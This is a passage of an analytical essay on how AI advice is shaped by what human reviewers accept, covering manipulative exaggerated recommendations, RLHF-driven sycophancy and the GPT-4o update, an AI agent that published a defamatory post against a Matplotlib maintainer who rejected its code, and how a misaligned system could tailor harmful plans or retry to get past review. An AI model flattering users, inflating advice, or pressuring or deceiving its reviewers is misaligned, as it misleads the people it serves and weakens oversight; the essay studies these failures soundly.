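| Recommendation | Value if followed | Chance of acceptance | Expected value |
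|---|---|---|---|
| Close the sales team | $500,000 | 20% | $100,000 |
| Merge the two teams | $300,000 | 70% | $210,000 |
| Have both teams use the same data | $50,000 | 95% | $47,500 |

Closing the team is the best action, but recommending a merger produces more value on average because a merger is more likely to be accepted. The system should recommend closure only if its chance of acceptance is above 42%. It also shouldn't just recommend the option people are most likely to accept, which is sharing data, because that would achieve very little.

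*The Best Decisions Are Not the Best Advice* develops this idea for sequential decisions. In its main model, a person follows the system's advice a fraction θ of the time and otherwise does what they have always done. The goal is to find the advice that produces the best results given θ, rather than the advice that would be best if people always followed it.

The paper's example shows how good advice can do harm if people follow only part of it. Current practice produces a steady gain. The recommended route produces the same gain plus a small bonus, but it passes through an unfamiliar situation in which people's old habits cause a lasting loss. For example, a doctor might agree to start a new treatment and then manage it like the old one. In one set of figures from the paper, following the advice fully is worth 10% more than current practice, but following it 90% of the time is worth 9% less,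 and following it half the time is worth 45% less. With these figures, the advice does more harm than good unless people follow it at least 95% of the time.

The plan to close the sales team could fail in a similar way. The chief operating officer might move the analysts but never tell finance which figures the sales managers need, leaving the company without a usable report. If the system can predict this, it may do better to recommend a smaller change that still works when people carry out only part of it.

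Accounting for whether people will follow advice has also helped in practice. Workers in Alibaba's warehouses often ignored an algorithm's advice on box size. *The Best Decisions Are Not the Best Advice* describes a study in which researchers changed the advice for orders where workers would probably overrule it. Overrides fell by 19.3% and packing time by 4.5%. The fall in packing time matters more, because a system can always reduce overrides by recommending what people would have done anyway.

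### When tailoring becomes manipulation

A system that recommends the merger could also tell the chief operating officer that closure would save $200,000 more but that the head of sales would probably block it. He could then decide whether to push for closure anyway. If the system doesn't mention closure, he may think the merger is the best option. The head of sales would have blocked the closure without having to object, and the company's records would show only a recommendation that everybody accepted.

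Exaggerating a recommendation to offset people's own opinions is harder to defend. *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (Liu and Sinchaisri, 2026) models an adviser who knows that people will combine the advice they get with their own opinion. Suppose the best discount for last season's coats is 20%, but a shop manager thinks it is 10% and gives an AI system's advice and this opinion equal weight. If the system recommends 20%, the manager will set 15%. The system has to recommend 30% to get the manager to set 20%.

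If the manager also consults a chatbot that suggests too small a discount, the system has to exaggerate even more. Liu and Sinchaisri tested a simple version of this in a forecasting game with 69 participants. They shifted one source's advice to offset the error in a personal AI assistant's advice. The participants' final forecasts became more accurate on average but still contained errors. In choosing the shift, Liu and Sinchaisri had assumed that participants would ignore their own first guesses, but they didn't.

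The exaggerated advice leads to the right discount but misleads the manager about what the system calculated. It can also backfire, because a manager who trusts the system completely will set a discount of 30%. The same method works for any goal. In the model, the adviser's target may be the truth or something the institution wants, such as clearing the stock before the quarter ends.

One way to tell helpful tailoring from manipulation is to ask whether the tailoring would still work if the reviewer knew about it. The merger would still be a sensible proposal if the officer knew why the system had chosen it. The 30% recommendation would not work, because a manager who knew the system had inflated the figure would adjust for it.

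Advisers may have reason to tailor their advice even if they prefer the same projects as the person they advise. In *Pandering to Persuade* (Che, Dessein and Kartik, 2013), an adviser knows more than the boss about several projects and shares the boss's preferences among them, but ignores the benefits of rejecting them all. If the boss finds rejecting them all moderately attractive, the adviser leans towards projects that look better to the boss, even when another project would benefit them both more. An AI system rewarded only when people carry out its recommendations would be in a similar position.

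### Training on approval

Many developers train language models with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Raters compare pairs of answers and choose the better one. Developers train a second model, called a reward model, to score answers in a way that predicts these choices. They then adjust the main model to make high-scoring answers more likely, while limiting how much that model changes.

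This can amplify a slight preference for agreement. Suppose that when users state a false belief, a model agrees with them 20% of the time, and raters prefer the agreeable answer to the correct one in 60% of comparisons. If the reward model learns this preference exactly, the standard method gives

odds of agreeing after training = odds before training × 1.5^*k*,

where 1.5 is 60% divided by 40%, and *k* is larger the further the developer lets the model move from its starting point. If *k* is 10, the trained model agrees 94% of the time, just like the system in the earlier example after ten rounds of retraining.

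*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) analyses this process formally. It defines *sycophancy* as agreement with a false belief that the user's message reveals, though the word more broadly means an AI system's tendency to tell people what they want to hear at the expense of accuracy. The process requires raters to prefer sycophantic answers, and they do seem to. *Via Negativa for AI Alignment* (2026) cites experiments in which raters preferred such answers to correct ones at significant rates. It argues that collecting more comparisons can't solve the problem, because a comparison doesn't show whether the preferred answer was better or just more agreeable. This may be too pessimistic, since raters with the time and expertise to check the answers would probably choose differently.

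Human ratings, the usual explanation for sycophancy, may not be its only cause. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) measures sycophancy at different stages of training. This is useful because ratings can't explain any sycophancy that a model showed before its developer used them.

The best-known case of sycophancy after a change in training is an update to GPT-4o, the model ChatGPT used at the time. OpenAI finished releasing the update on April 25, 2025. The model began to flatter users, validate their doubts, fuel their anger and urge them to act on impulse. OpenAI started withdrawing the update three days later.

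OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. In OpenAI's early assessment, this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. The company didn't report testing each change separately, so the ratings may not have been the main cause. In an earlier statement quoted by Willison (2025), it said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". Such feedback can reward bad advice because a user can click thumbs-up long before finding out that the advice was bad.

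User approval helped OpenAI both to train the model and to decide whether to release the update, so two of the processes described above were involved. Some of the company's expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but it had scored well on automated tests, and a small group of users who tried it responded mostly positively. None of OpenAI's pre-release tests specifically measured sycophancy. The company released the update on the strength of the users' response, and later called this "the wrong call".

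### How sycophantic AI models are

Sycophancy remained common after that update. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested 11 leading models and found that they affirmed users' actions 49% more often than people did. If people approved of 40 out of 100 actions, for example, the models would approve of about 60. This happened even when the actions involved deception or breaking the law. In experiments with 2,405 people, a single conversation with a sycophantic model made participants less willing to take responsibility for a conflict and repair it.

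The participants also trusted the sycophantic models more. According to the study's October 2025 preprint, this gives developers an incentive to keep their models sycophantic. Newer models may behave differently.

Other researchers measure sycophancy by challenging a model's answer. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026) cites a study in which ten models changed their answers to 46% of classification questions when the user only asked "are you sure?" Some of those changes may have corrected mistakes, so a test called SycEval counts changes from right to wrong separately from changes from wrong to right.

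These figures depend heavily on the test. SycEval makes its challenges stronger as the conversation goes on, and *Are You Sure You're Sure?* points out that this makes it hard to separate the effect of a challenge's strength from the effect of its timing. That paper also cites research in which sycophancy changed substantially when users phrased the same thing as a question instead of a statement. Other tests measure how often a model repeats a user's political opinions or protects a user's self-image, and a model could do well on one of these tests and badly on another.

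### From users to organizations

There is strong evidence that AI models flatter individual users, and good reason to think that training on approval contributes to this. None of these studies tests whether an AI system that advises an organization learns to avoid recommendations that the organization's managers dislike. The claim that it does is an inference, and it requires that the system or its developer receive some signal about what those managers accept.

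Sycophancy towards a user could make advice less welcome to reviewers. If a finance analyst asks whether the company should close the sales team, in a way that reveals they hope for a yes, a sycophantic system may recommend closure, which would infuriate the head of sales. The system would shift towards her preferences only if her reactions affected its training, or if its instructions or notes described what she tends to reject.

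People who pass on AI advice adapt it to their managers. The Dutch intelligence officers, for example, edited the police system's predictions and later replaced them. A developer who trained a new system on the advice those managers accepted would teach it to imitate the officers.

A company could test for this kind of adaptation by giving a system the same data several times and changing only which executive will read the result. If the system recommends closing the sales team when the reader is the head of finance but not when it is the head of sales, it is tailoring its advice to the reader. To find out whether training caused this, the company would have to compare versions of the system from before and after it was trained on the managers' decisions.

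### An agent that attacked its reviewer

An AI system can also respond to rejection by putting pressure on the reviewer. In February 2026 an AI agent did this to Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer of Matplotlib, a widely used program for drawing graphs. He describes the incident in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (The Shamblog, 2026) and three later posts.

The agent, MJ Rathbun, ran on OpenClaw, software that lets people give an AI agent a personality and leave it to work on its own. On February 10 it proposed a change to Matplotlib's code that made one operation about 36% faster in tests, according to NDTV's *AI Bot Tries To Publicly Shame Developer After Its Code Gets Rejected*. Shambaugh closed the proposal because the project had reserved that task for human contributors.

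The agent then looked through Shambaugh's past work and published a blog post accusing him of prejudice and claiming that he felt threatened by AI and was protecting his "little fiefdom". Shambaugh says the post also presented invented details as fact. A second post listed lessons from the dispute, including "Fight back".

The project had reasons for its rule other than the organizational politics the agent accused Shambaugh of. AI tools had produced a surge of poor contributions that volunteers had to review, so the project required a human who could show that they understood any new code. It had also set this task aside for beginners. Shambaugh had found the possible improvement himself, and spent longer writing it up than the change itself would have taken. He did this so that a new programmer could learn from it and perhaps stay with the project, and that effort would be wasted on an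 AI agent.

Matplotlib's *Contributing guide* already limited the use of generative AI in November 2025, so the project didn't invent its restrictions in response to this agent. The current version bars AI agents from submitting code or commenting, and explains that beginners' tasks exist to bring in people who are interested in the project.

Shambaugh rejected the code because of who had submitted it rather than any fault in it. That doesn't make the decision wrong, because Matplotlib wanted new contributors as well as faster code. The maintainers decided only after the rejection that the improvement was too fragile and depended too much on the computer running it, and that they wouldn't have accepted it from a human either.

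The agent may not have acted alone. The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer* reports that the agent's operator later came forward anonymously and called the project a "social experiment". The operator denied ordering the attack or reading the post before it appeared, but had told the agent to blog often and to answer comments without asking first. The agent's instructions included "Don't stand down" and "Have strong opinions". Shambaugh puts the chance that the agent wrote and published the post without direction at 75%, that the operator directed or approved it at 20%, and that a human was pretending to be an AI at 5%. Caution is reasonable because people had posed as AI agents before. 404 Media's *Ars Technica Pulls Article With AI Fabricated Quotes About AI Generated Article* notes that a social network for AI agents had contained a lot of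 human activity.

Nothing suggests that training on approval caused the attack, and the agent's instructions are a more likely explanation. The agent later apologized and didn't attack anyone else. Its post didn't get the code accepted, but it hurt Shambaugh's reputation with some readers. He estimates that about a quarter of the online comments he saw took the agent's side, mostly where people had linked directly to its blog. A volunteer who expects the same treatment has a personal reason to accept an agent's next proposal, whether or not the code is good.

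## What selection for palatability does to safety

A volunteer who approves an AI agent's code to avoid a public attack has still approved it, and people who use the software will assume that somebody checked it. If politics decides what gets approved, people may be less safe than they think. The argument for this has four steps:

1. Organizations count human approval of AI recommendations as a safeguard.
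2. Approval protects people only if reviewers stop harmful recommendations more often than good ones.
3. Advice that would make things safer tends to be unwelcome, because it costs money, delays releases or admits fault.
4. So reviewers reject safety advice more often than other advice, while harmful but welcome advice gets through.

The first premise is hardly in doubt. Software projects rely on people to read proposed changes before accepting them, and some laws require human oversight of AI systems. AI companies treat a person's approval as a mark of quality. Anthropic, for example, uses its Claude models to search other people's software for security flaws. From January 2027, it will give projects less time to fix a flaw before it publishes the details, but according to Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026), the shorter deadlines won't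 apply to AI findings that no person has reviewed.

### What approval has to do

Reviewers who reject half of all recommendations at random prevent about half of the harm but also lose half of the benefit. The organization could get the same result with less effort by asking the AI system for half as many recommendations. Review does better than this only if reviewers are more likely to reject a harmful recommendation than a beneficial one (a likelihood ratio above 1).

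Rejecting a recommendation can also be the riskier choice. A reviewer who is generally suspicious of AI advice protects people by refusing a recommendation to drop a safety check, but endangers them by refusing one to repair a faulty brake.

Reviewers of AI-written code accept a good deal of harmful work. *Insights into Security-Related AI-Generated Pull Requests* (Rabbi, Turzo and colleagues, 2026) examined 675 security-related changes that AI agents had proposed to popular open-source projects. The researchers scanned each project's code with and without the proposed change and found that 104 of the changes (15.4%) introduced at least one apparent security flaw. Maintainers accepted 52.4% of all the changes, including many of the flawed ones, and often rejected changes for social or procedural reasons, such as inactivity or missing tests.

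They did reject the worst change, which set off 109 alerts. An alert also doesn't prove that an attacker could exploit the code. More than a third of the alerts concerned inefficient text-matching rules, which might let an attacker stall a program but not take it over.

### The engineers who advised against launching Challenger

The best-known example of an unwelcome safety warning comes from the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart 73 seconds after its launch on January 28, 1986, killing all seven people on board. Hot gas had leaked through a booster rocket joint that was sealed with rubber O-rings. Engineers at Morton Thiokol, the contractor that made the boosters, had feared that cold weather would stop the rings from sealing. The evening before the launch, Thiokol advised NASA in writing not to launch below 53°F (12°C).

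NASA officials challenged the advice, and Thiokol's team asked for a break to discuss it privately. Aerossurance's *NASA Challenger Launch Decision* describes how senior managers then reversed the recommendation without seeking their engineers' agreement. A colleague had told one of these managers to "take off your engineering hat and put on your management one".

The Presidential Commission that investigated the accident concluded that the managers had changed their position to accommodate a major customer. If so, their reason was political, since with less business to lose they would have reached a different answer from the same evidence.

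The people who made the final decision to launch Challenger never rejected the engineers' advice, because they didn't know that Thiokol had first recommended against launching, or that its engineers still opposed the launch after its managers changed their minds. The Presidential Commission thought it highly unlikely that they would have launched if they had known all the facts. Anyone who later checked how they responded to Thiokol's advice would have found that they followed the recommendation that reached them.

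Engineers had been giving unwelcome advice about the space shuttle's booster joint for years. The Presidential Commission found that NASA did not accept its own engineers' judgement that the design was unacceptable, and that as the joint's problems got worse, NASA played them down in management briefings.

Honest error may have contributed too. Thiokol's charts showed that hot gas had also leaked past the O-rings in a launch at 75°F, which seemed to undermine the claim that cold was the problem. Aerossurance cites the statistician Edward Tufte, who argues that data on O-ring performance in every launch would probably have changed the decision. Even a manager with no stake in the contract might have found the original charts unconvincing.

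We can't tell from Challenger how often organizations ignore correct warnings, because people remember it for how it ended. If NASA had waited for a warmer day, nobody would have learned that the delay saved seven lives, and the engineers might have become known for causing expensive delays. This is the selective labels problem again, and it is especially bad for safety advice, because a successful warning prevents the accident that would have shown it was correct.

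### How managers treat people who challenge them

Research on ordinary workplaces suggests that managers do hold unwelcome advice against the people who give it. Burris (2012), in *The Risks and Rewards of Speaking Up*, compares challenging suggestions, which aim to change accepted policies or practices, with supportive ones, which defend them. Institute for PR's *Upward Communication* summarizes the three studies involved:

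- In data from 281 restaurants, managers gave better performance ratings to employees who made supportive suggestions, and tended to rate those who made challenging ones as poorer performers.
- In an experiment, 45 business students and professionals played the part of managers and read about an employee who had spoken up. They rated the challenging employee as less loyal, more threatening and worse at the job, and were less likely to accept the employee's ideas.
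- In another experiment, 51 teams of four undergraduates planned how a small chain of bookshops should supply its new music departments. Team leaders were less likely to endorse the ideas of members who challenged them.

Real differences in performance might partly explain the restaurant data, but they less easily explain the first experiment, because its participants judged an employee they had only read about. The studies compare types of suggestion rather than right and wrong ones, so they can't provide a likelihood ratio. Other research has found that speaking up can help employees, because managers value suggestions for improvement. *Speaking Up vs. Being Heard* (Burris, Detert and Romney, 2013) was an attempt to reconcile these findings.

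Safety advice doesn't always challenge current practice. Advice to keep an existing inspection defends current practice, so managers may welcome it. Advice to drop the inspection is a challenge, so the habit that leads managers to ignore warnings could also lead them to refuse a dangerous shortcut. Warnings about new hazards are the most likely to be ignored. They also tend to reach the manager who approved the product, because that is often the person who can fix it. MIT Sloan Management Review's *When Employees Speak Up, Companies Win* points out that leaders can feel especially threatened by proposals to change things they helped create or are responsible for.

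A manager can't accuse an AI system of disloyalty in the same way, so a warning from one might cause less offence. But the warning often reaches the manager through a person, who has a relationship to protect. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) reports that software developers moderate AI comments on their colleagues' code, partly to make the comments more precise and partly to reduce social tension. Developers have good reason to check the comments, since 54% said that they were incomplete at least half the time. But a developer who softens a comment to avoid tension may also make a correct warning seem less urgent.

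A programmer's standing may matter as well. *Does AI Code Review Lead to Code Changes?* (2025) found that newcomers to a project acted on 16% of valid review comments, compared with 3.3% for the most experienced contributors. The experienced contributors may have disliked being corrected, or may have known the code well enough to see that a comment didn't matter.

### Security proposals from AI agents

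Reviewers who dislike safety advice would reject security proposals more often than other proposals. Siddiq, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Security in the Age of AI Teammates*, using more than 33,000 code changes proposed by AI agents, of which 1,293 concerned security. Maintainers accepted a smaller share of the security changes than of the rest, and took longer to decide on them.

The safety argument predicts this pattern, but rejection was more closely related to how complex and wordy a proposal was than to whether it mentioned security, so a dislike of safety probably isn't the main reason. Maintainers also have good reason to examine security changes closely, because a mistake in one can create a new way to attack the software. Rabbi and colleagues, who used the same collection of proposals, found apparent flaws in roughly one in seven security changes.

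These proposals are also a mild test of the premise, because the agents mostly did supporting work, such as adding tests, writing documentation and improving how programs handle errors. Such changes don't imply that anyone was negligent, and they seldom delay a release. A recommendation to withdraw a product would be a better test of how organizations treat unwelcome safety advice.

### Two advisers under the same review

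A thought experiment shows how much such treatment could matter. Suppose a company plans to release 100 models of electric heater, ten of which have a fault that could start a fire. Two AI systems advise on every release. One is always right but tactless. It recommends delaying the ten faulty models and names the engineers who botched the tests. The other is agreeable and recommends releasing all 100.

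The reviewers can't detect the fault themselves. They accept every recommendation to release a model but only 30% of recommendations to delay one, and the company sells any model they don't delay. Each faulty model has a 5% chance of causing a fire in its first year.

| | Tactless system | Agreeable system |
|---|---|---|
| Correct recommendations | 100 | 90 |
| Recommendations accepted | 93 | 100 |
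| Faulty models sold | 7 | 10 |
| Chance of a year without fires | 70% | 60% |

Perfect advice prevents only three of the ten dangerous releases. The company may also fail to notice which system is better. The agreeable one has the higher acceptance rate and causes fewer arguments, and the company will probably get through the year without a fire with either one. After enough fires, the tactless system would have an impressive record, because it would have warned about every model that caught fire. But the company would see that record only if someone had kept the rejected warnings and was willing to bring them up.

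If the first system made the same recommendations without naming anyone, and reviewers accepted 60% of the delays, the company would sell four faulty models instead of seven. This tailoring is harmless because it changes only the tone. But reviewers may mostly dislike the delay itself, which tactful wording can't remove. If the developer then trained the system on their reactions, it could become sycophantic and stop recommending delays.

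The example also assumes that the tactless system never raises a false alarm. If it recommended delaying 50 models to catch the same ten, reviewers might reasonably ignore many of its warnings. In practice, a company has to work out whether its reviewers are ignoring good warnings or bad ones.

### The backlog of AI-found software flaws

That problem arises on a large scale with software flaws that AI systems find. In April 2026 Anthropic launched Project Glasswing, in which it and its partners use Claude models to look for flaws that attackers could exploit. Anthropic reports many of the flaws in open-source software to its maintainers, who are often volunteers.

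Most of these reports haven't yet led to a fix. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) describes how Patrick Garrity of the security firm VulnCheck reviewed Anthropic's public ledger of findings. He counted 217 that Anthropic had marked as fixed and 4,866 more that it had reported to maintainers, which would mean that maintainers had fixed only about 4%.

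That percentage is too low. Anthropic (2026) also publishes a dashboard, which gave these totals on November 2:

| Stage | Findings |
|---|---|
| Possible flaws found by Claude models | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Reported to maintainers | 5,087 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 |
| Fixed by maintainers | 629 |

KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026) explains that the larger number of fixes includes every repair maintainers have published, whether or not they replied to Anthropic's report. By this count, maintainers have fixed about 12% of the reported flaws. KIberblick also notes that VulnCheck sells data on software flaws, which may explain VulnCheck's harsh tone but doesn't make its figures wrong.

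Progress also looks faster on the dashboard's count. The ledger gained only 15 fixes between September 8 and November 2, as Garrity points out in VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026). The dashboard gained 208 in about the same time, up from the 421 it showed when he wrote *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* in September. Many of the remaining reports may also be recent, since in September the ledger listed 2,096 flaws as reported but not fixed, less than half the November figure.

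Some of the reported problems don't warrant a fix. Outside firms confirmed 94.2% of the findings they reviewed, but Anthropic sent 3,225 of its 5,087 reports to maintainers without that check, in some cases because the maintainers had asked for every report. Daniel Stenberg, who leads the widely used data-transfer program curl, received 45 reports. Poireault writes that of the 34 Stenberg had analysed by early November, 19 weren't security flaws and six were of low severity.

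Claude also seems to exaggerate how serious flaws are. Among findings that both had rated, Claude called 91.5% critical or high in severity and maintainers called 51.3% that severe, according to Garrity. Maintainers might understate the danger of flaws in their own work, but they also know how people use their software. A flaw in code that no outsider can reach may be real but not worth the time to fix. The dashboard counts such flaws as confirmed, so even a perfect maintainer would leave some confirmed flaws unfixed.

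### Politics or lack of time

The evidence suggests that lack of staff and time explains much more of this backlog than politics does. Most of the backlog built up before any maintainer could object. Anthropic wants people to know about the flaws its models find, but outside firms had reviewed only about a sixth of them. In *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026), the company says it is "bottlenecked on our human capacity" to check the findings.

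Maintainers are short of time too. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that several said they were severely overstretched, and that some asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly because they needed longer to design repairs. Other people are also using AI to find flaws. The Atlantic Council cites curl's lead developer as saying that the rate of security reports had doubled in a year. Maintainers had acknowledged 71% of Anthropic's reports by November, which suggests that most were not simply ignoring bad news, though acknowledging a report takes much less effort than acting on it.

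Companies that fix their own software have moved faster. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser while testing an Anthropic model, and business customers used another Anthropic tool to fix more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks. Embarrassment is probably not the main obstacle, since these companies have customers to lose and should have been reluctant too. Anthropic attributes the difference largely to companies repairing their own code, while open-source repairs usually depend on volunteers.

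The comparison doesn't rule out politics, though. These companies had chosen to look for flaws, so they were probably keen to fix them. A company can also repair its own code quietly, whereas a maintainer who gets a report from Anthropic knows the details will eventually become public.

A shortage of time can have a political cause. An engineer may truthfully say there is no time to fix a flaw, but the reason may be that an executive kept the security team small because new features bring more credit than repairs. Many companies also depend on open-source software without paying for its upkeep, and Anthropic (2026) describes the people who defend it as facing "severe resource shortages". Counts of unfixed flaws can't show how much of this shortage is political, because they don't record who set staffing levels.

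Anthropic's new deadlines may provide some evidence. For reports it sends from January 1, 2027, it will cut the usual time before publication from 90 days to 30 for the more serious flaws and to 45 for the rest. Publication gives maintainers a stronger reason to fix a flaw but no more time to work on it. If they have been putting off repairs they could easily make, the deadlines should speed them up. If they are already working as fast as they can, Anthropic will mostly just publish more unfixed flaws. The result will be hard to interpret, because Anthropic is also offering maintainers free tools and suggested repairs, and busy maintainers may respond to the deadlines by neglecting other work.

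### Warnings inside AI companies

How staff at AI companies respond to warnings from their own models could matter even more, since those staff decide what to release. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026) reports the number of repairs, but not how many issues staff decided to leave alone or how many issues AI systems found. Anthropic's dashboard covers what other organizations do with its models' findings. Neither source measures how often a developer's staff accept correct or false warnings from its models.

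The closest example is OpenAI's release of the sycophantic GPT-4o update despite some expert testers' doubts, although those warnings came from people rather than an AI. OpenAI seems to have chosen a welcome result over an unwelcome one, but it might have made the same mistake without any politics, because the testers had only a vague impression to set against favourable numbers.

### Whether friction protects people from a misaligned system

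Slow, political review might protect people in a way that the safety argument overlooks. An AI system may be *misaligned*, meaning that it pursues goals its developers and users don't want. If it recommends something dangerous, an organization may be glad to have several stubborn reviewers. If a recommendation needs three signatures and each reviewer independently signs half of everything at random, only one recommendation in eight gets through, whether good or bad. An organization that fears a catastrophe much more than it values ordinary improvements might accept losing most good recommendations in order to block most dangerous ones.

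The Challenger disaster offers some support for this view. If every engineer at Thiokol had held a veto, any one of them could have stopped the launch, whatever the managers wanted.

Reviewers who refuse recommendations at random only do what the organization could do by using the AI system less. Extra vetoes give more protection than that only when the harmful recommendations are also the unwelcome ones. When people like the harmful recommendations, extra vetoes mostly block other recommendations. Suppose that each of three reviewers independently signs 80% of welcome recommendations and 20% of unwelcome ones. About 51% of welcome recommendations then get all three signatures, compared with 0.8% of unwelcome ones, so a dangerous plan that everyone likes is 64 times as likely to pass as a warning that everyone dislikes.

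An AI system can also try again with almost no effort. If a plan has a one-in-eight chance of approval each time, and reviewers judge each attempt independently, it has a 74% chance of being approved at least once in ten attempts.

Reviewers will probably dislike harmful recommendations that threaten their own authority. A misaligned system might want control of a budget, or the power to act without a manager's approval, and the people who would lose that control have a selfish reason to refuse. The Pennsylvania judge who objected to being treated as a robot would be a useful obstacle to such a system. This protection could be valuable because more resources and authority might help a system pursue almost any goal. But people don't always see losing authority as a threat. The Dutch police managers were happy to receive a single slide telling them what to do, and an overworked manager might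 gladly hand over routine approvals one at a time.

Other harmful recommendations make the reviewers' lives easier. Skipping a test brings a release forward, and reducing the monitoring of an AI system saves its operators money and work. The harm may fall on customers, or on whoever runs the department in three years. Reviewers acting out of self-interest have little reason to refuse these recommendations, and may push aside a colleague who objects.

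The condition is least likely to hold for a misaligned system that can predict its reviewers' reactions. Such a system could compare many ways of achieving its goal and recommend the one its reviewers would like best. Reviewers might then prefer its harmful recommendations to an honest system's good ones, and adding reviewers with the same tastes would make little difference. A reviewer who could recognize the harm would still help, but because of their judgement rather than the friction they add.

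Friction also delays repairs, which gives attackers more time to exploit the flaws. One reason Anthropic gives for its shorter deadlines is that a flaw one AI model can find is increasingly likely to be found by another. While a repair waits for a maintainer's approval, an attacker with a similar model needs no approval to look for the same flaw.

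## Designing review that depends on correctness

Adding reviewers helps little if they all favor the same harmful advice. For review to protect anyone, acceptance has to depend on whether a recommendation is right, and the organization needs a way to check that it does. Laws on AI oversight address only part of this problem.

### What oversight rules assume

The best-known rule is Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act. It covers systems the Act classes as high-risk, such as those used to screen job applicants or decide who gets a loan. Developers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. An overseer must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. A separate article requires organizations that use these systems to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority.

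The EU planned to apply these duties from August 2, 2026. Amendments adopted in 2026 moved the date to December 2, 2027 for most high-risk uses, and to August 2, 2028 for AI in products already covered by their own safety laws, such as lifts.

Article 14 requires developers to help overseers stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine too readily. It doesn't mention the opposite mistake of rejecting correct advice, and neither article requires overseers to have no personal stake in the outcome. The head of sales could be competent, trained and fully authorized, and still block a recommendation because it would take away six of her staff.

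In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Green (2022) examined 41 policies and found that they generally let governments use algorithms as long as a person oversees them. But research suggests that people oversee algorithms badly, often following wrong advice and overriding good advice. The policies therefore make flawed algorithms look acceptable without making them safe. They also shift blame for an algorithm's mistakes from the agency that bought it to the employee who was supposed to catch them. Green would require agencies to show that an algorithm is appropriate for the decision and that the proposed oversight works. The public would then have a say in whether to adopt it.

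The bail judges who did worse than an algorithm support Green's view of human oversight, while the hotline workers who noticed faulty risk scores show that oversight doesn't always fail. Later work has mostly tried to find out why it works in some cases and not others. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, argue that telling people about automation bias isn't enough, because its causes include the system's design and the conditions in which people use it. They want technical standards to reflect research on how people work with AI, and to hold the organizations using a system responsible as well as its developer.

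Berger and colleagues, who found across ten datasets that people are poor at telling right advice from wrong, also tested having a person and an AI system judge each case separately. A second person broke the tie when the two disagreed. This was more accurate than showing people the AI's advice in all ten datasets.

Suppose a second person breaks the tie whenever the first disagrees with the AI system. If the AI is right 80% of the time, each person is right 70% of the time, and their mistakes are unrelated, the final decision is right 82.6% of the time, more often than the AI or either person alone. The second person reviews only 38% of cases. But if the second person always shares the first one's opinion, they outvote the AI whenever they disagree with it, and accuracy falls to 70%. A tie-breaker from the sales department would therefore be of little use in deciding whether to close the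 sales team.

### Auditing the reviewers

Green's demand for evidence that oversight works is one that a company can try to meet. Suppose an AI system made 1,000 recommendations last year and reviewers accepted 600 of them. The company picks 100 accepted and 100 rejected recommendations at random and asks a panel to grade each one as correct or wrong. The panel doesn't know which ones the reviewers accepted. It finds that 85 of the accepted recommendations and 75 of the rejected ones were correct. Scaled up to the whole year, that gives:

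| | Correct | Wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted | 510 | 90 | 600 |
| Rejected | 300 | 100 | 400 |
| All | 810 | 190 | 1,000 |

Reviewers accepted 63.0% of the correct recommendations (510 of 810) and 47.4% of the wrong ones (90 of 190), a likelihood ratio of about 1.33. Dividing the percentage of accepted recommendations that were correct (85%) by the percentage of rejected ones that were correct (75%) gives 1.13, which isn't the likelihood ratio because it doesn't compare how reviewers treated correct and wrong advice.

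These reviewers responded only weakly to correctness. They raised accuracy from 81% to 85% but rejected 300 correct recommendations. If the system were right only half the time, the same likelihood ratio would raise accuracy to 57%. Having reviewers like these would not justify using such a poor system for important decisions.

The sample is also too small for a firm conclusion. Given the role of chance in which recommendations the panel graded, the true ratio for the year could plausibly be from 0.97 to 1.83. If the panel graded 300 from each group and found the same percentages, the range would narrow to 1.17–1.51.

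A larger sample doesn't correct the panel's own mistakes. If the panel misgrades one recommendation in ten at random, the reviewers look worse than they are. In this example, a measured ratio of 1.33 would then correspond to a true ratio of about 1.9. Prejudices that the panel shares with a reviewer can make the reviewer's judgement look better than it is. For example, a panel of former sales managers might grade a recommendation to close a sales team as wrong for the same reasons that the head of sales rejected it. Panel members can also show automation bias, especially if they read the AI system's persuasive explanation before forming an opinion.

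It may be hard to keep the panel from knowing what happened, since everyone in the company knows whether the sales team still exists. The panel could include outsiders, and it should work from the documents available at the time, so that it grades the advice rather than how things happened to turn out.

A company can also test reviewers with recommendations that it knows are wrong. Airports test screeners in a similar way, using software that inserts images of weapons into X-rays of luggage. These tests measure how often reviewers accept wrong advice and don't require a panel, but they cover only the kinds of mistake that somebody thought to plant. The company also has to make sure nobody acts on the planted recommendations. An invented plan to close a team could do real damage before anyone explains that it was a test.

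### Splitting the results by who loses

An overall likelihood ratio of 1.33 doesn't show whether politics is to blame. To find out, the company can divide the recommendations according to whether they would cost the reviewer staff, money or authority. Somebody who doesn't know the reviewers' decisions should do the sorting, because it is tempting to decide afterwards that a rejected recommendation must have threatened someone. The year's results might look like this:

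| Effect on the reviewer | Correct advice accepted | Wrong advice accepted | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Would lose something | 120 of 320 (37.5%) | 30 of 80 (37.5%) | 1.00 |
| Would lose nothing | 390 of 490 (79.6%) | 60 of 110 (54.5%) | 1.46 |

Here reviewers distinguish correct from wrong advice only when following it wouldn't hurt their own interests. They accept advice that would hurt them half as often as other advice, although it is correct almost as often.

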